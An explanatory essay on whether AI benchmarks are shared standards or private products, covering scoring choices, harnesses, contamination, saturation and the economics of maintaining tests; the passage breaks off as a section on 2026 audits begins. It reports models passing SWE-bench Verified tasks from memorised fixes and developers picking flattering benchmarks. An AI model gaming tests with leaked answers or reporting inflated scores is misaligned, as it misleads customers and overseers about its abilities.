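# Are AI Benchmarks Shared Standards or Private Products, and Who Should Maintain Them?

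## What an AI benchmark consists of and who makes them

An AI benchmark is a fixed test for AI models, made up of a set of tasks, an answer key and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. People take the score as a measure of some ability, such as programming, or of some risk, such as readiness to help with a crime. Developers (the companies and groups that build AI models) publish benchmark scores in their announcements, customers use them to compare products, and officials use them to track how fast the technology is advancing. Legislators have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" and so face stricter duties.

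The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a wall or a stone, rested a levelling rod on it, and measured heights from there. Engineers later borrowed the term for tests that compare computers, and AI researchers adopted it from them.

### From a question to a percentage

Suppose some researchers write a 200-question test of how well AI models read commercial contracts, and a year later a company announces that its new model scores 83% on it. That score depends on many decisions, and the researchers made only some of them.

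Benchmark makers begin with the construct, the ability or risk they want to measure. "Reading a contract" could mean finding a clause, working out what it obliges someone to do, or noticing that two clauses conflict. A model may do the first well and the last badly, so its score depends heavily on which meaning the makers choose. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78% defined their construct, though nearly half of those definitions concerned something on which experts disagree. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. Their example is GSM8K, which uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model that solves the problems has shown something about its mathematical reasoning, but the score alone cannot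 establish how much.

A benchmark's items are its individual questions. The 200 items are a sample of all the questions one could ask about contracts. If the researchers use short English leases because those are free online, models will probably do better than they would on shipping agreements. In 12.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the makers took all their items from a readily available dataset. The reviewers give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

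Someone then writes the answer key. Suppose the model's answers match the key exactly on 144 of 200 items, a score of 72%. A lawyer reviews the key and finds four wrong entries. The model had answered three of those items correctly, so its score rises to 147 out of 200, or 73.5%.

The scoring rule decides what counts as a match. The most common rule is exact matching, which 81% of the reviewed benchmarks use at least in part. Under this rule, "thirty days" fails if the key has "30 days". A more forgiving rule accepts five more answers and raises the score to 76%. Other makers give partial credit or use a second AI model to mark the answers, and the choice of that model also affects the score. The rule must then combine the 200 marks into one number. A plain average gives a question about a notice period the same weight as one about unlimited liability, which a lawyer would find odd. Haupt,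 Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that researchers have given this step far less attention than the better-known faults of benchmarks.

Running the test requires a harness, the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. Many authors call it a scaffold. For a simple quiz, the harness is little more than the wording around each question, but even that can vary. The research institute Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a quiz of 198 hard science questions. Each package used its own wording, and most had different default settings for randomness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across such settings. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

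An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools. Its harness controls what the model sees at each step, what happens when a tool fails, and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected figures from a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between first and sixth. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) ran 22 pairings of model and harness on three benchmarks each and found that the ranking of the models could reverse from one harness to another. The effect varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates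 how well different harnesses agree about the ranking of models, and gets 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, with wide margins of error on both. If the harness in the contract test gave the model a search tool and the model then got six more answers right, its score would be 79%.

Next, the tester runs the benchmark. Connections can time out during the run, or a hosting company may cut long answers short. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older software test. If four of the contract questions get no answer, the tester can count them as failures or leave them out. Leaving them out raises the score from 79% (158 of 200) to 80.6% (158 of 196).

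Models also answer differently from one run to the next. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 0.733 on the first run of a 15-task test and 0.867 on an identical rerun. Careful testers therefore average many runs. Suppose this company instead runs the contract test five times, keeps the best result, 162 of 196 (82.7%), and rounds it to 83% in the press release.

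The model is the same throughout. Most of these steps have a respectable reason, and several could as easily have lowered the score. The score is also subject to sampling error. If the 200 items are treated as a random draw, a true score of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 6 points either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test when comparing results.

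When a company publishes a score, it need not mention the search tool, the four missing items or the other four runs. It also chooses which benchmarks to mention at all. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases of 2025 by 11 developers and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements, 63.2% of which only one developer used. A company can also present a benchmark as measuring a different construct. LiveCodeBench was built to test programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under "reasoning" or, in one case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

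A score announced in a press release may then appear on a leaderboard, a published ranking of models by score. The leaderboard's operator decides whether to retest every model in one harness or accept scores from elsewhere. Epoch AI does both on its benchmarking site, running some tests itself and taking other results from official leaderboards and primary sources. Finally, an index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number, using weights its maker chooses. Suppose model A scores 83 on contracts and 60 on coding, and model B scores 75 and 70. B leads by 72.5 to 71.5 with equal weights, but A leads by 75.3 to 73.3 if contracts count double.

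### Design and content, and two ways a test wears out

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues sort most of these parts into two groups, design and content. Design is what a benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Content is the items, the answers, the scoring rule and the way of combining scores. For the contract test, the design would include the researchers' account of what reading a contract involves, and perhaps a study showing that practising lawyers rate the high-scoring models as better readers. The 200 questions and their key are content. The harness belongs to neither group, and whoever runs the test often supplies it.

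The division is useful because a maker can publish one group and withhold the other. The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university applicants, publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well it predicts college grades, but keeps its live questions secret. Private content means items or answers that a maker withholds from developers and the public.

When benchmark makers keep test items secret, the usual reason is to prevent contamination, which is the presence of those items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, in which the model solved 10 out of 10 easy programming puzzles from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. Benchmark items are also harder to keep secret than school exam questions, because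 testing a commercial model over the internet requires sending it every question in full, and the developer's servers can record them.

The other problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for it. There must be no statistically reliable difference between the top models, and their scores must be close to the highest that the test allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which better models may end. The paper measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, a gap of two gives 0.02, and five models with the same score give 1. On this measure, nearly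 half of the 60 benchmarks in the sample showed saturation. The paper acknowledges a weakness in the formula, which is that it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% look as saturated as five bunched at 95%.

### Who makes benchmarks

The best-known tests of a few years ago were academic, and anyone could download their questions and answers. GLUE (2018) was a collection of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU (2020) was a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Models saturated GLUE within a year. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark makers responded to saturation with broader and harder knowledge tests, then with tests of agents, and lately with tasks from professional work. Over the same years, more makers began to keep their test items private, and results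 came to be announced on company blogs instead of in scientific papers.

Universities still write many benchmarks, but companies contribute more to the ones that developers advertise. Among the mostly academic papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 230 had only academic authors, 186 had authors from both academia and industry, and 33 had only industry authors. Baack and colleagues counted individual authors for the benchmarks that developers chose to advertise in 2025, and found that 43.9% came from industry and 39.0% from universities. For benchmarks published that year, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

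Six kinds of organisation make AI benchmarks. An academic group at Stanford University makes HELM and publishes its prompts, the models' answers and the scoring code. Two nonprofit research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, together built MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks that Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses. OpenAI, an AI developer, highlighted ten of its own benchmarks in its 2025 releases. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers, runs the SEAL leaderboards on questions that it doesn't publish. MLCommons, an industry consortium, makes AILuminate, a benchmark for the risks and reliability of AI systems. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software on images that the vendors never see.

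### Two views of what a benchmark is

One view is that a benchmark is a common definition, like a unit of measure. Once enough people refer to it, anyone can use it and nobody has to keep producing it. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) uses a definition that reflects this view, in which a benchmark is something a research community has adopted "as a shared framework for the comparison of methods". In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) find that a small group of benchmarks and institutions holds most of the influence, and they call this concentration "coordination infrastructure". However, their data exclude private benchmarks because they come from a registry that admits only openly licensed ones.

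On the other view, a benchmark is a product that takes work to make and keep up to date, and several firms can supply it, as with credit ratings. The 63.2% of advertised benchmarks that only one developer uses resemble such products more than a system of units. Whether such a market would work well is in dispute. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that it would produce too few good tests, because the maker bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models how competition can lead to failures even when each benchmark is sound.

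Which view is right affects how a benchmark is funded. A definition costs money once, when its authors write it, while a product needs paying customers, and the likeliest are the developers whose models it tests. The answer also affects who may correct a wrong answer, replace the 200 questions or retire the test, and whether rivals and regulators have to accept the change. It also affects how far outsiders can trust the scores. Anyone with enough computing time can check a score on an open test, but when a firm sells a test with private content, outsiders mostly have to take its word.

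## Whether a benchmark is a shared definition that no one needs to produce

If a benchmark is like a unit of measure, nobody should have to buy it, just as nobody buys the metre from a supplier. Economists have studied the same problem for weights, test methods and computer connectors, and their work helps show how far the comparison holds for AI tests.

### Two questions and four kinds of goods

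Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a supplier can shut out people who don't pay.

A sandwich is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A subscription television channel is excludable, because the company can cut off anyone who stops paying, but it is not rival, because a new viewer takes nothing away from existing ones. Economists call this a club good. Fish in the open sea are a common good, because every catch leaves fewer for other boats and nobody can easily keep a boat away. Street lighting is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good.

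Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* credits much of this understanding of public goods to the economist Richard Musgrave, who developed it between 1937 and 1973. Economic models generally use Paul Samuelson's mathematical version. In that version, n people divide a total quantity X of a private good among themselves, so x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X. Each person can use the whole amount of a public good, so x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. Whether a public good is worth its cost therefore depends on the sum of what it is worth to each person.

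Suppose a reliable test would save each of 30 firms $100,000 and would cost $1 million to make. Together the firms would save $3 million, so the test is worth making. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose $900,000, while a firm that let someone else pay would still save $100,000. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait, and if they all do, the test won't be made.

Kallhoff (2022) points out in *Why Societies Need Public Goods* that clear cases of public goods are rare. A good can also change class. A broadcaster that scrambles its signal turns a public good into a club good, and a benchmark maker does much the same by withholding the questions.

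### Standards as goods

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger took up this question for standards in a 1983 paper, "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods". Bunduchi, Williams and Graham (2004), in *Between public and private*, quote his definition of a public good, under which everyone may use a standard and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. For example, a trader who weighs grain in kilograms leaves the unit just as available to other traders. Kindleberger also wrote that standards matter to so many people because they lower the cost of doing business for everyone. But as his title indicates, he did not think every standard was a public good.

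Bunduchi and colleagues describe how a standard can become a club good, meaning that one company's use leaves no less for others but outsiders can be excluded. During the 1990s, companies in computing and telecommunications set up more than 140 private consortia to write technical standards, partly because the official standards bodies were slow. A consortium can restrict who takes part in the work and who may use the result.

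Tassey's *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999) divides standards by their relation to the product. A product-element standard fixes part of the product itself, such as a personal computer's operating system. A nonproduct standard is a tool that a whole industry uses, such as a test method, a scientific database or a reference material.

This distinction largely determines who is willing to pay. A company that owns a product-element standard can earn a great deal from it, as Microsoft did, so companies compete hard to make their own version the standard. A good test method makes every firm in the industry more efficient without giving any of them an advantage, so it gets less attention, even when the whole industry depends on it. Tassey adds that test methods often come from a different branch of science than the industry's main technology. Engineers who are expert in circuits,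 for example, may know little about measuring very small lengths.

Tassey concludes that industry left to itself invests too little in such standards, and that governments often have to share the cost. In the late 1990s, the semiconductor industry was spending $4–5 billion a year on measurement equipment. Over the previous 25 years, funding for measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had halved relative to American industry's R&D spending. Tassey worked at NIST, which stood to gain from his conclusion, but the validity of his argument about incentives doesn't depend on where he worked.

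Tassey was writing about chips and machine tools, long before today's AI benchmarks, but his description of a test method closely fits a benchmark that all developers use. Such a benchmark is likely to be short of money for the same reason. The description fits less well when one developer writes and advertises the benchmark, because the test may help that developer more than its rivals.

### The argument for the definition view

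The view that a benchmark is a common definition rests on three premises:

1. A benchmark is a rule for assigning numbers to models.
2. People can share a rule at no cost.
3. Once people have agreed on a rule, it keeps its meaning without further work.

If all three are true, nobody needs to produce a benchmark, apart from the people who first write it down.

Some historical evidence supports this. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) describes more than 2,000 ancient weights from places as far apart as Britain and Mesopotamia, used over a period of some 2,000 years. They consistently fall between 8 and 10.5 grams. Merchants seem to have arrived at this unit by trading with one another, without a decree from any ruler. The unit was loose, however, since a 10.5-gram weight is 31% heavier than an 8-gram one. That was evidently precise enough for Bronze Age trade, but it would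 be too imprecise for a modern pharmacist.

### Testing the premises on the metre

Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Anyone can use this definition for free without leaving less for others, so as a shared rule it fits the definition view completely. But before a carpenter can measure a shelf, someone has to turn the definition into a physical length, which specialists call realising the unit, and then transfer that length to tape measures and factory instruments.

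Tassey traces this process for computer chips. A chip's conducting lines are a small fraction of the width of a human hair, and manufacturers have to measure them precisely because a single faulty mask (the stencil for a circuit pattern) can spoil tens of thousands of chips. They calibrate their measuring equipment against a reticle, a small portable plate with lines of known thickness and spacing. An authoritative laboratory such as NIST certifies the reticle with a laser interferometer, a more accurate instrument that is too delicate to send around. The interferometer in turn depends on the basic standard for length. Tassey regards only basic standards like this one as pure public goods, which governments provide entirely. Further down the chain, industry shares the cost, and chip makers buy their own instruments.

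Sharing the metre was also expensive. Eighteenth-century France had about 250,000 local weights and measures, and even a pound of wheat differed from a pound of flour. The revolutionary government sent expeditions to measure the Earth, made platinum prototypes and wrote the metric system into law in 1795. It also printed conversion tables, sent physical standards to the towns, hired inspectors and penalised people who didn't comply. Many people kept using the old units anyway. Napoleon allowed them again in 1812, and the metric system became permanently compulsory only in 1840. India made the change between 1956 and 1962, and according to the World Bank, its railways alone had to revise more than 35,000 standard drawings, which took a long time because there were too few draftsmen.

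Keeping the metre's meaning fixed has also taken work. The metre was once defined as the length of a metal bar. In 1875, 17 countries signed a treaty creating the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which gave its members certified copies of the bar. In 1960 scientists redefined the metre as a multiple of a wavelength of light from krypton, and in 1983 they adopted the present definition. Both times they chose the numbers to keep the length the same, as nearly as they could measure it.

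### Testing the premises on three AI tests

The 200-question contract test is scored by counting the correct answers to those particular questions. Because its definition refers to a specific object, the test is more like the old metre, which was defined by a metal bar, than the modern one. If the test's makers publish all of it, though, anyone can make a perfect copy in a second, which was not possible with the bar. Sharing the questions then costs almost nothing, although running the test still takes computing time and a harness.

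A benchmark's scoring rule doesn't always keep its meaning. A plank doesn't grow longer because a carpenter has seen the metre bar, but a model's score can rise because the model saw the test questions in training. The scores then no longer measure how well the model reads contracts, even though the rule is the same.

A defender of the definition view could answer that the real rule is more general, such as the share of correct answers to a certain kind of question about English-language leases. A leak would then do less harm, because any new set of such questions would work. But writing the new set and checking that it is as hard as the old one is the benchmark's equivalent of realising the metre, and it requires paying lawyers.

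When a benchmark's makers withhold the questions, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards, outsiders know only part of the rule. They may know, for example, that a test has 200 questions about contracts and uses exact matching, but they can't compute a score from that. The premise that people can share a rule without losing anything fails here, because sharing the questions would end the secrecy that protects them. A developer who wants a score has to ask the holder of the questions to run the test, and the holder can refuse or charge a fee. Secrecy may keep the score meaningful for longer, but only while the holder guards the questions and leaves them unchanged.

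Some rankings have no fixed questions. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. On the usual chess scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, so a 100-point lead corresponds to 64%.

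The formula is free for anyone to use, but it is useless without votes. Every new model needs new votes, so the work of producing this benchmark never stops. The operator must keep attracting visitors, and someone must pay for the answers they read. The ratings also have no fixed meaning. Only the differences between them count, and those depend on who is voting and what they ask. If visitors switched from asking for poems to asking for code, the order of the models could change even though nobody had altered a model or the formula.

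### Sorting a benchmark's layers

A benchmark is really several goods at once, and the economists' two questions have different answers for each of them.

| Layer | Does one use leave less for others? | Can anyone be shut out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct and scoring rule | No | Not after publication | Public |
| Items, if published | Reading them doesn't, but training on them does | No | Common |
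| Items, if withheld | Very little, as long as they stay secret | Yes | Club |
| Test run | Yes, it takes computing time and staff | Yes | Private |
| Ranking | No | Only if readers have to pay | Public, or club with a subscription |
| The name's authority | Yes, only one version can be the official one | Yes | Private, or club if a consortium holds it |

The construct and the scoring rule fit the definition view best. Once the makers of the contract test have published their account of what reading a contract involves and how to mark an answer, anyone can use both forever. But if the scoring rule relies on a second AI model to mark the answers, and that model is a commercial product, its owner can charge for it or withdraw it.

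Published items are harder to classify. They resemble a public good in that any number of researchers can read the same question without using it up. But researchers need questions that models have not seen before, and the supply of these can be depleted, like a stock of fish. A developer who trains on published items gets a higher score and makes the test less informative for everyone else, and nobody can easily prevent it.

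Running a benchmark test is an ordinary service. A computer that is busy testing one model isn't available for another, and the tester can turn away customers who don't pay. But once a result is published, anyone can share it. This makes it harder for a firm to earn a living by selling rankings to readers, which is one reason to charge model developers instead.

Anyone can copy the questions in an open benchmark, but whoever controls its name decides which copy counts. If the contract test is open, the lawyer who found the four wrong entries in its answer key can correct them and publish her own version the same afternoon, but nobody has to accept it as the contract test. Developers will keep quoting scores on the original until whoever controls the name adopts the correction.

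Berg (1988), in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry*, describes a similar case in early microcomputers. In the mid-1970s the Altair, the first microcomputer for hobbyists, set the number of pins on the connectors between the machine's parts, and a modified form of its design became the industry standard. The standard got a generic name, the S-100 bus, partly so that no company would have a special advantage. It also determined what each pin did, and such a decision can favour one firm over another. Berg therefore likens a standard to a potentially private good whose ownership technical committees assign. Choosing the questions for a benchmark's second edition can favour one firm over another in much the same way.

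A consortium can share this power among its members, though not always equally. Bunduchi and colleagues studied Origo, which writes data standards for the British life insurance and pensions industry. Anyone could join for an annual fee, and it had 410 members, more than half of them software vendors. Only the 19 insurance companies that paid a much larger fee as sponsors could sit in the forum that set its priorities. Insurers also held 8 of the 15 seats in the group that decided technical strategy. That group was open to all members in theory, but members needed the right expertise and enough time, and small firms of financial advisers usually had no IT department.

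People who call benchmarks public goods and people who call them products can therefore both be right about the same benchmark, if the first group means the scoring rule and the second means the test run. The contract test's makers could give away their construct and scoring rule and still charge for runs on withheld questions, just as instrument makers charge for their equipment although the metre is free. The classes also suggest that money will be short for definitions. A firm can charge for a test run, but it would struggle to sell a better definition of "reading a contract", since everyone could use the definition once it was published.

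### The value of agreeing on one test

Defenders of the definition view can concede most of the points so far and still reasonably reply that what matters about a standard is that people agree on it, and that agreement is valuable even when the standard is imperfect. The metre is an example. The French scientists meant it to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but they made it about 0.2 millimetres too short. Hardly anyone has had reason to care, because people use metres to compare lengths with one another, and any agreed length would do for that.

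The same reasoning applies to a benchmark with some bad questions. If ten developers report scores on it under the same conditions, a customer can at least compare them, which wouldn't be possible if each developer reported a score on a better test of its own. Berg makes the related point that computer standards reduce uncertainty for both buyers and sellers by giving them a focal point, something that each can expect the others to choose. He also warns that outsiders who impose a standard too early, while the technology is changing fast, may discourage innovation.

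Agreement of this kind can also sustain itself. Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish two problems that standards can address, a coordination problem and a prisoners' dilemma. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to do what the others do. Suppose developer A's model looks better on test X and developer B's on test Y. If both report X, A gains 3 and B gains 2; if both report Y, A gains 2 and B gains 3; and if they report different tests, customers ignore the scores and both gain nothing. B would prefer that both report Y, but once A has settled on X, B would lose by switching, so nobody has to enforce the agreement or pay to maintain it.

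This supports the definition view, but only partly. Most advertised benchmarks have only one developer using them, so many developers evidently expect to gain something from a score that nobody can compare with a rival's. Disagreeing therefore sometimes has a benefit. The comparison with the metre is also imperfect, because someone buying a two-metre shelf doesn't need to know the size of the Earth, while a law firm that chooses a model by its contract score does want to know how well it reads contracts. If the test mostly measures how well models find clauses, the firm may choose the wrong model even though all ten scores are comparable.

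Someone also has to produce a common test, and this presents developers with a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose checking half of the answer key costs 6, and each checked half is worth 4 to each of two developers. If both pay for a half, each gains 8 and spends 6, for a net gain of 2. If only one pays, it loses 2 and the other gains 4. Each is better off not paying whatever the other does, so neither pays, and both miss the net gain of 2. The wrong answers then stay in the key, even if the two developers agree completely about which test to use.

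## Why benchmarks need upkeep and what it costs

Correcting wrong answers in the key is only part of the upkeep that a benchmark's users would have to pay for. Even a test with a perfect key becomes less informative as models improve and as its questions end up in training data. Somebody then has to write new questions, check them, and run the models again.

### Saturation, contamination and errors

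A benchmark can saturate without anyone misbehaving. Suppose the five best models all answer the same 120 of the contract test's 200 items correctly. Those items no longer affect how the five rank, which leaves at most 80 that do, and fewer if all five fail some of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports that models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the harder test that followed GLUE, in less than 18 months. Newer tests can saturate faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

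SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, is especially exposed to contamination. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. But the programmers' own fix is online, where AI companies collect training data. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Google's model, given only one task's identification number, recited parts of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

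Errors in a benchmark can make scores too low or too high. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

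Errors also make contamination worse. When a test requires a name that isn't in the task description, a model is most likely to pass if it has already seen the answer, so the task ranks models by what they have read. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter.

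### A model of wear

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang put saturation and contamination into a few equations. They write the score s of a model as

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's true quality. The bias ξ is a systematic gap between score and quality, such as the boost from leaked answers. The noise ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. For a model of given quality, the score's variance is Var(ξ) + σ² / B², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so halving the validity quadruples the part that comes from noise.

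"Validity" has a narrower meaning here than in "construct validity". It describes only how sharply the items separate current models. A spelling test could have high validity in this sense and reveal nothing about reading contracts. The formula is

B = Σ ωⱼ · φ(θⱼ − c) · (1 − zⱼ)

Item j has weight ωⱼ and difficulty θⱼ, and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ gives the item's separating power, which is greatest when difficulty equals capability and decreases as the two move apart. The value of zⱼ ranges from 0 for an item nobody has seen to 1 for an item that developers or their models can fully predict.

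Esposito and Zhang don't specify the shape of φ beyond its single peak. This worked example uses φ(x) = exp(−x²) and three unseen items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, each with weight 1.

| Capability of the best models | Power of item 1 | Power of item 2 | Power of item 3 | Validity | Noise variance, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.74 | 0.6 |
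| 3 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 12.9 |

The test improves at first, as models become capable enough for its harder items. But by the time capability reaches 4, validity has dropped from 1.39 to 0.39 and the noise variance is about 13 times what it was. A noise standard deviation of 3 points would have grown to nearly 11. If the items also leak, so that z is 0.5 for all three, validity halves to 0.19 and the noise variance quadruples, making the total increase about 50-fold.

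The equation makes more sense if s is an estimate of ability calculated from the raw score, rather than the raw score itself, because raw scores on a saturated test bunch together and vary less from run to run. When every model scores about 98%, one mistake can move a model from first place to fifth, so a small change in raw score implies a large change in estimated ability.

A tester can reduce noise by adding items or averaging more runs, but this doesn't remove bias. If one developer trained on the answers and another didn't, the unfair gap between their scores will remain even after a thousand runs. The equations also have no term for a wrong answer key. A broken item that every model fails doesn't help distinguish models, so it could be counted as zero in the sum, while one that only contaminated models pass should be counted as part of the bias.

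Upkeep enters through an equation for how validity changes from one period to the next. A fraction δ of the old validity wears away, and new work adds an amount A:

B(next) = (1 − δ) · B + A

A test with a validity of 1.39 that loses 40% of it each year must gain 0.56 a year to stay level. The fraction lost each year, δ, rises with model capability and with exposure, which secrecy can limit. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate δ for any actual benchmark, so their equations show why upkeep never ends but can't be used to budget for it.

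### The price of harder questions

In the worked example, adding one unseen item of difficulty 4 brings validity back to 1.39 when capability is 4. A single new item can therefore restore all the validity the test has lost, but it is likely to be expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that an item's cost rises faster than its difficulty. If an item of difficulty θ costs θ² thousand dollars, the original three items cost $14,000 in total and the new one costs $16,000.

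Cheaper items are a practical substitute for harder ones only if they are still close to the frontier. Three more items of difficulty 3 would cost $27,000 and add slightly more validity than one item of difficulty 4. Matching that one item with items of difficulty 1 would take about 8,100 of them and cost $8.1 million. These figures depend on the shape chosen for φ, but they illustrate the paper's claim that many ordinary question writers can't replace a few excellent ones.

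The paper supports its claim that excellent professionals are scarce with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15–25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those who did the hardest quarter of the tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter. For example, a lawyer who makes $100 an hour in her main job and could get $110 for easy tasks might get about $138 for hard ones.

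micro1, the source of these data, has an interest in the conclusion. The company describes its business in a job advertisement, *Expert Recruiter*, as supplying "elite human expertise" to leading AI developers, and a paper that calls such expertise scarce and possibly underpaid is good for that business. Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to the company's page for *The Benchmark Ceiling* and his World Economic Forum profile. The May 2026 working paper calls micro1 a "talent platform" without mentioning his job there. Esposito and Zhang, who is at Harvard University, also wrote a companion paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), with Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive.

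These pay figures come from a single platform and cover many kinds of training and evaluation work, not just writing benchmark items. They also compare easy and hard tasks over the same period, so they can't show that costs will climb faster and faster as models improve. A premium of 28 points is fairly modest, so if hard items are becoming much more expensive, most of the increase probably comes from the hours they take. For example, a typical problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Someone also has to invent and check each problem.

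### Whether makers spend too little

*The Benchmark Ceiling* also expresses the public-goods problem as a formula. V(B) is what a benchmark of validity B is worth to everyone, C(I) is the cost of investing an amount I in it, and α is the share of the benchmark's value that its maker collects. A planner acting for society would maximise V(B) − C(I), while a private maker maximises αV(B) − C(I). At the planner's chosen level of investment, the last dollar spent brings society a dollar of benefit but the maker only α dollars, so the maker invests less.

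Suppose spending I million dollars on a test creates benefits worth 4√I million dollars. The planner spends $4 million, which creates $8 million of benefits and a net gain of $4 million. A maker who keeps a quarter of the benefits does best by spending $250,000, a sixteenth as much as the planner. That creates $2 million of benefits, of which the maker gets $500,000, for a profit of $250,000.

The algebra is sound, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below one. Esposito and Zhang list the size of α as an open question. It is probably small for a test that anyone can download and larger for one that a developer uses mainly to guide its own engineering.

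A firm can also gain from a test in ways that benefit nobody else. If developer A's model is good at finding clauses in contracts but poor at spotting conflicts between them, A can publish a test that consists mostly of finding clauses. Developer A may win sales this way without customers learning anything useful, and the revenue can pay for an expensive test. The private gain then has little to do with V(B), so the formula for underinvestment doesn't predict how much A will spend.

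The paper covers this in a later section, where firms can influence the weights or the choice of items. It concludes that the market produces too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. This conclusion is more convincing than the underinvestment result alone, and it changes the remedy. Total spending on benchmarks could already be too high while spending on useful ones is too low. In that case, a general subsidy would partly pay for more advertising.

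### The repair record

In 2026, two organisations published audits of three prominent benchmarks, and the results give some idea of how much repair such tests need.

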